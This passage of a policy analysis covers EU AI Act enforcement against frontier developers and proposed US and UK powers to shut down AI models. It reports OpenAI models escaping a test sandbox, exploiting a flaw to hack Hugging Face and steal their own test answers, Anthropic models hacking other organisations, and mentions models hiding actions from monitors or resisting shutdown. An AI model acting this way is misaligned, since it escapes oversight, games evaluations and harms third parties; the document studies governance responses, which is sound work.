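Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applied to Meta. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information, but for the first year Meta could ignore such requests without risking a fine.

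Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only in part, which suggests that companies had more choice than the US government implied when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Twelve months without penalties

The AI Office spent the year collecting information and holding what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It called these talks its "first tool of choice" and said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the supervision of that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

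The Commission had planned to rely on a panel of independent scientists to warn it about dangerous models during the enforcement gap, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But the panel was slow to start. Days before the gap ended, the Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the panel had "recently" held its first meeting.

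Of the safety documents published that year, xAI's have the most suggestive timing. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, having missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework. It published both documents on 20 August, three weeks after agreeing to sign the Code's safety chapter and before California's SB 53 became law. But researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and that criticism alone may have prompted it to publish. The Act did not yet require the report, because developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

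The EU's effect on the other leading developers is harder to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks and model reports before the Act's duties began, and a new version published after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 could be a response to that law, to the EU's rules or to neither. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even though it had signed the Code.

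The Code may have had a larger effect on documents that outsiders cannot see. Signatories must give the AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most advanced models, but can publish a shorter version or, in some cases, nothing. If developers ran extra tests to fill in these reports, only they and the AI Office would know.

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. These summaries are a better test of how developers behaved in the year without penalties, because most developers had not been publishing them voluntarily and SB 53 does not require them. Another California law, however, has required some disclosure of training data since January 2026. By August 2026, many developers had provided only cursory information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.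 Some of the gaps were lawful, since older models have until 2027 to comply.

The compliance condition predicts this pattern. Having a safety framework required little extra work from the leading developers because they already had one. Publishing a detailed summary of training data could be expensive because it might help a copyright owner sue, and a company that ignored the duty could not be fined for at least a year. Developers also replace their leading models every few months, so a company releasing a model in autumn 2025 could expect to have replaced it by August 2026. That gave companies less reason to comply early to avoid being in breach at that point, though some might still have done so.

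In June 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model, which the EU had sought for months, according to The Next Web. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had pointed out that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary, Agence Europe reported. Anthropic may have decided to give voluntarily what the Commission could soon demand. But it had also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, so it may have been willing to share the model anyway once the two sides agreed on terms.

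A developer may comply fully without changing its models. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on this. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for its European customers. The other is that signatories will follow the Code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. The changes that outsiders could see in the first year were mostly in documents, which fits the first view better, but outsiders could not see what developers did during testing.

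### Products that reached Europe late

Several companies had delayed products in Europe, or kept them out altogether, before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Data protection |
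| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple held it back in 2024 and released it in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | From 2024, Meta's licence excluded companies based in the EU | Data protection |

The AI Act can't have been the main reason for these decisions, though Meta also complained more generally that European regulation was unpredictable. The decisions show that companies will delay a product even in a market as large as the EU. Three of the four products arrived within a year, so their makers postponed their launches rather than leaving the market. The Commission has more leverage over frontier developers than Australia had over Meta's news service, because a developer would lose far more revenue by keeping a frontier model out of Europe for good than Meta would by dropping news in Australia.

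Europe's wait for Mythos says little about European law, because Anthropic had restricted that model everywhere.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received them, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training data summary. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and after that the company risks a fine.

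The requests came soon after two serious incidents. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the hidden answers to their own test, according to The Next Web. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations, Fortune (2026) reported.

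OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline. California's law did not cover the hack, so the European reporting duty may be why a regulator received a report, although OpenAI also disclosed the hack publicly.

By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

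On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission had therefore not opened a formal case against either company, fined either one, or restricted a model. It can evaluate a model or ask for changes without opening a case. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

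### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is released, and both incidents happened during testing. If these lawyers are right, the Act has a gap similar to California's.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test stopped being a laboratory exercise once the model attacked another company's computers. The developers could answer that the phrase refers to tests planned for the real world, and that nobody planned these break-ins.

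One of the two OpenAI models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. If the hack came after that, OpenAI would find it harder to say that it was testing an unreleased model. Both companies may have a separate defence based on timing, since they disclosed the incidents before 2 August 2026, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until that date.

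The Commission may find it easier to fine a company for how it answers questions. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". A developer therefore has reason to answer carefully even if it thinks the Act does not cover its tests.

### Tariffs and a small staff

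The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. He also threatened substantial tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) of the danger that Washington would treat enforcement of the AI Act, too, as an attack on American commercial interests.

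In terms of the earlier model, tariffs raise K, the cost to the government of invoking its power. A tariff on European cars or machinery could cost Europe far more than a fine on an AI developer would bring in. But the Commission fined Google even though the Trump administration had already attacked its digital rules, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Trade pressure has evidently not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies, though it could still lead to smaller fines or make the Commission wait for a better time to announce them.

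The US government could also obstruct an evaluation directly. An export order like the one it sent Anthropic in June could leave a developer unable to obey both the US and the EU if the order came during a European investigation.

The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

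A shortage of staff would affect some powers more than others. A few officials can send the same questions to 30 companies, but checking the answers takes much more time and expertise, and evaluating a frontier model takes specialists whom the developers also want to hire. So far the Commission has used the power that needs the fewest staff and is least likely to provoke the US government, so its record does not show whether staffing or concern about the US reaction limits it more.

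Four months is also a normal pace for the Commission. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. Cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would come about as quickly. None of the early cases under the Act led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously.

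Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission in a letter to use its new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The six-month mark falls in early February 2027.

If the Commission drops the hacking cases, developers will not know whether it lacked the will or the legal authority to pursue them. They could learn more from what happens to companies that still have not published a training data summary. The Commission can easily prove that a document is missing, and the research exemption does not protect a company that has already released its model. Some of these companies may also be European, and fining those would give the US government no reason to retaliate.

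## The shutdown powers proposed in 2026

After the US government used export law to halt Anthropic's models in June 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic drafted powers designed specifically for halting AI models. Congress had enacted none of them by early October, according to Perez, so no developer has yet had to respond to one. But developers can already see in the drafts what officials would have to prove, how fast they could act and whether they could order something milder than a shutdown.

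### What the proposals would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after a "covered incident".

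The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives the same month, would mainly set up a system of disclosure and outside assessment. Section 8 adds an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that its developer is still training or using only internally.

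Politico published a third text on 16 October, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To block a model under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a court (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Only a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could grant the request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

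| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened outside testing, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Similar figures, if the risk comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | A federal judge |
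| Court review | After the order | After a final order, with very little before that | Before the order |
| Lesser steps | Suspending particular accounts or uses | Limits on particular users, purposes or channels | None reported |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; ten years in prison if wilful | None reported |
| Drills | None | None | None reported |
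| Expiry | None | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; the power does not | None reported |
| Source | U.S. House of Representatives | U.S. House of Representatives | Stanciuc; The News International |

In May, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. The bill was still going through Parliament in late July.

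California nearly adopted a related duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He partly revived the bill in September 2026.

### Could officials act in time?

Lieu and Moran cited two recent events as reasons for their bill: the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and the June order against Anthropic, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). As written, the bill might not have applied to either event.

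Officials worried about Fable 5 because researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Nobody had reported any deaths or a loss of control, and the Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident has occurred. The Hugging Face hack did damage, but it began in a test, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Officials could argue that the test ended when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The European Commission faces a similar dispute over its exemption for testing.

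An order would also have come too late to stop that attack. Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. The bill would give developers 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

Other parts of the trigger are very broad. An incident occurs whenever a model hides an action from a monitoring system or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, even if no harm results. Minor incidents could be common, and officials would presumably not act on most of them. If developers file dozens of reports and never receive an order, they will think one is less likely, as firms do when other breaches draw no response. Officials could slow this loss of credibility by using the milder steps, such as making a developer suspend a single account.

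The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anyone is hurt. Licensed outside evaluators would assess the largest developers at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an evaluator within a year after the department licensed the first available one. The emergency power would have no such delay, so for the first year or more the secretary might have to rely on tests that developers had agreed to.

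The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without a finished technical assessment. The FDA, by contrast, had to complete a written evaluation of the hazard before it could send a recall notice.

A final order requires a full finding, and evidence of an "imminent" catastrophe may be hard to produce. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". Judges once asked OSHA how many workers asbestos would kill within six months, and a judge might ask Commerce a similar question about a model that could help someone build a weapon. Commerce would face an easier legal test than OSHA did, because the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

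The threshold for deaths or damage also affects how often officials could act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American frontier AI bills set it at more than 50 to 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harms such as disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is much lower than the other bills', at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but officials could act only after that harm had occurred.

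### Acting first or asking a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days. During that time a developer could get a hearing at the Commerce Department, but a court could hear only a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic's models were off the market for less than three weeks in June. A similar order under this bill could begin and end before a judge considered whether the government had good reasons for it.

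That speed makes the threat of an order more credible, because a developer knows that officials can impose a costly delay even if they would later lose in court.

Anthropic's draft would weaken the threat. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators. Suppose officials would try to halt a model in 10% of the cases that meet the trigger, and a halt would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer's expected loss per case is $100 million if officials can act without a judge's approval, and $50 million if they must first persuade a judge who agrees half the time. The developer would spend $70 million on extra safeguards to avoid the $100 million loss, but not to avoid the $50 million one.

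Officials might, however, be more willing to ask a judge for an order than to issue one themselves, because the judge would share the blame for a mistake. An order that a judge had already approved would also be harder to dismiss as political.

Fines alone might not make a developer obey. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day. If most of that came from one model, paying the Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day could cost less than shutting the model down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few executives would defy a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an order could also face prison.

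### Objections and replies

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The American bills name a decision-maker, so the criticism applies better to their conditions for a shutdown. Lieu replies that his bill would give the government "clear authority and process" and let it match its response to the severity of an incident. That flexibility would limit the damage from a badly judged order, but developers would still not know which incidents are serious enough to prompt one.

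Political abuse is a more serious worry, because both secretaries answer to the president, and Anthropic has already persuaded one court that the government punished it for its speech. The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection by requiring the secretary to explain an order in writing, list the conditions for lifting it and notify Congress within three days. But a developer that suspected retaliation might have to wait for a final order before a court would hear its claim.

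The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage a repeat of the June order, but officials might avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreigners. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add a new power while leaving export controls and the Defense Production Act available.

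A shutdown would also hurt people who depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether developers must be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. If a hospital could fall back on last year's model, officials would have less reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown, so this protection for users would also make the threat of a shutdown more credible.

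Anthropic's draft tells the judge to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available, according to Hashim. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but the wording favours the developer.

The switch could itself be dangerous. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the Kill Switch Act in principle, told Computer Weekly that attackers might steal the switch, fake an order or hold it for ransom. A false alarm might also shut down a critical system. The bill includes no method for developers to check that an order is genuine, though the department could add one in its rules.

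### Why developers might want such a power

On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, a power that would cover Anthropic's own models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company also proposed fines tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal with one OpenAI made eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a deployment.

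Two days after Amodei's essay, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Anthropic responded that it accepted a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A developer that expects officials to intervene in some form may prefer a statute with defined triggers and review by a judge to a sudden order by letter.

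The October draft seems to reflect that concern. It would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. The timing partly supports this, but Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon when it made its bolder proposal in June. If fear of officials explains the change, the export order must have added a lot to that fear. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to want fewer legal risks.

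Anthropic said the draft was consistent with its June framework. Hashim reports that after the backlash, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Developers could gain in other ways. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would replace many state rules on frontier AI with federal ones. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, argues that customers will trust AI agents with more important work if someone can stop them.

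Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds in these proposals weaken that charge, since most of the duties would apply only to the largest companies.

A developer might also want the government to stop all developers at once, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal for coordinated checkpoints on AI capabilities, according to Perez. Shutdown orders would not solve this problem, because they apply to one developer at a time and its competitors could carry on and take its customers.

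### Drills and expiry dates

Perez uses an accident to show that a power can be easy to use and still go unused. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a railway station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

Neither House bill requires officials and developers to practise a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would require the government to check that a developer had obeyed an order, but not to test the switch beforehand. A drill might involve slowing a model for ten minutes at a quiet hour, or moving a few customers to an older version. Officials would learn which users a real shutdown would hurt, and developers could practise spotting a forged order.

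Practice would also keep the power credible. The Federal Reserve set up its emergency lending much faster in 2020 than in 2008, while the FDIC neglected its plans for winding up large banks. Drills interrupt service, though, and a failed one would show developers that the government wasn't ready.

Neither House bill gives its power an expiry date. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider thresholds that technology may have made obsolete. But officials would have less reason to act tough as the date approached, and a developer could hold out until then. The power could also lapse because Congress failed to renew it on time, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025.

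Expiry dates for individual orders have fewer drawbacks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. An official may be more willing to halt a model for three months than indefinitely, so the limit could make an order more likely. The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

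### Missing powers and missing switches

Existing laws rarely cover the details of a shutdown. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None of the seven fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system could restart. Of the two House bills, only the Kill Switch Act would make the developer preserve the model's weights and activity records, and only the FRONTIER Act would cover restarting.

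Perez also studied how often anyone stopped AI systems that were causing harm. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents, following rules he had set in advance. He kept 1,213 of the incidents, and in about 80% of those (roughly 970) he found no instance of anyone stopping the system.

The study identified what was missing in each case where someone could have stopped the system but didn't. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional authority, and for physical harms and systems that act on their own, it was mostly the technical ability to stop them. This supports the Kill Switch Act's requirement that developers build and maintain a switch, because a power to order an AI agent's shutdown would often have been useless without one.

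The 80% figure does not measure how often a shutdown power would work. A collection of harmful incidents leaves out cases where somebody intervened before harm occurred, so it probably makes stopping look rarer than it is. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system also requires a judgment about something that did not happen, and two language models may agree on that judgment because they share the same mistaken assumptions.

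### When technology outruns a power

The powers in earlier cases faded because officials stopped using them, courts narrowed them or the public came to depend on the firms. A power over AI can also fade because the technology changes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI development would still be able to. Barnett is writing about international limits on training, which are much broader than the American bills, but some of the same problems apply to both.

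Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Even at the slowest of those rates, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 1 × 10²⁵ after two years. The emergency power would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

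The Commerce Department could not correct this by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the threshold but not lower it. The newest models would probably stay covered, since leading developers keep using more computing power, but the bill would not cover models that reach the same dangerous abilities with less. The Kill Switch Act handles this better by requiring the government to update its definitions every year. Anthropic (2026) set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its June framework and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

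Open-weight release is harder to deal with. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but Barnett notes that a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A shutdown order to the developer would not stop copies that others had already downloaded. Officials who had ignored earlier breaches could regain credibility by acting on the next one, but they could not recall those copies.

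The FRONTIER Act could stop such a release in advance because it covers development and internal use. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first, so it could not stop a release whose only danger was what people might do with the weights. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, August 2026), Lieu cited hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" as the reason to pass the bill that year. A developer still controls a closed model, although a sufficiently capable system might resist being stopped.

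Even developers that keep a model's weights private make many copies of it during training, and Barnett argues that nobody can yet prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. An American official ordering one company to suspend one product could probably accept less certainty.

Barnett argues about what could happen, so he gives no date by which these powers would stop working. He thinks governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and recommends they start tracking chips and AI capabilities now. Congress could follow that advice and still decide later that no model was dangerous enough to shut down.
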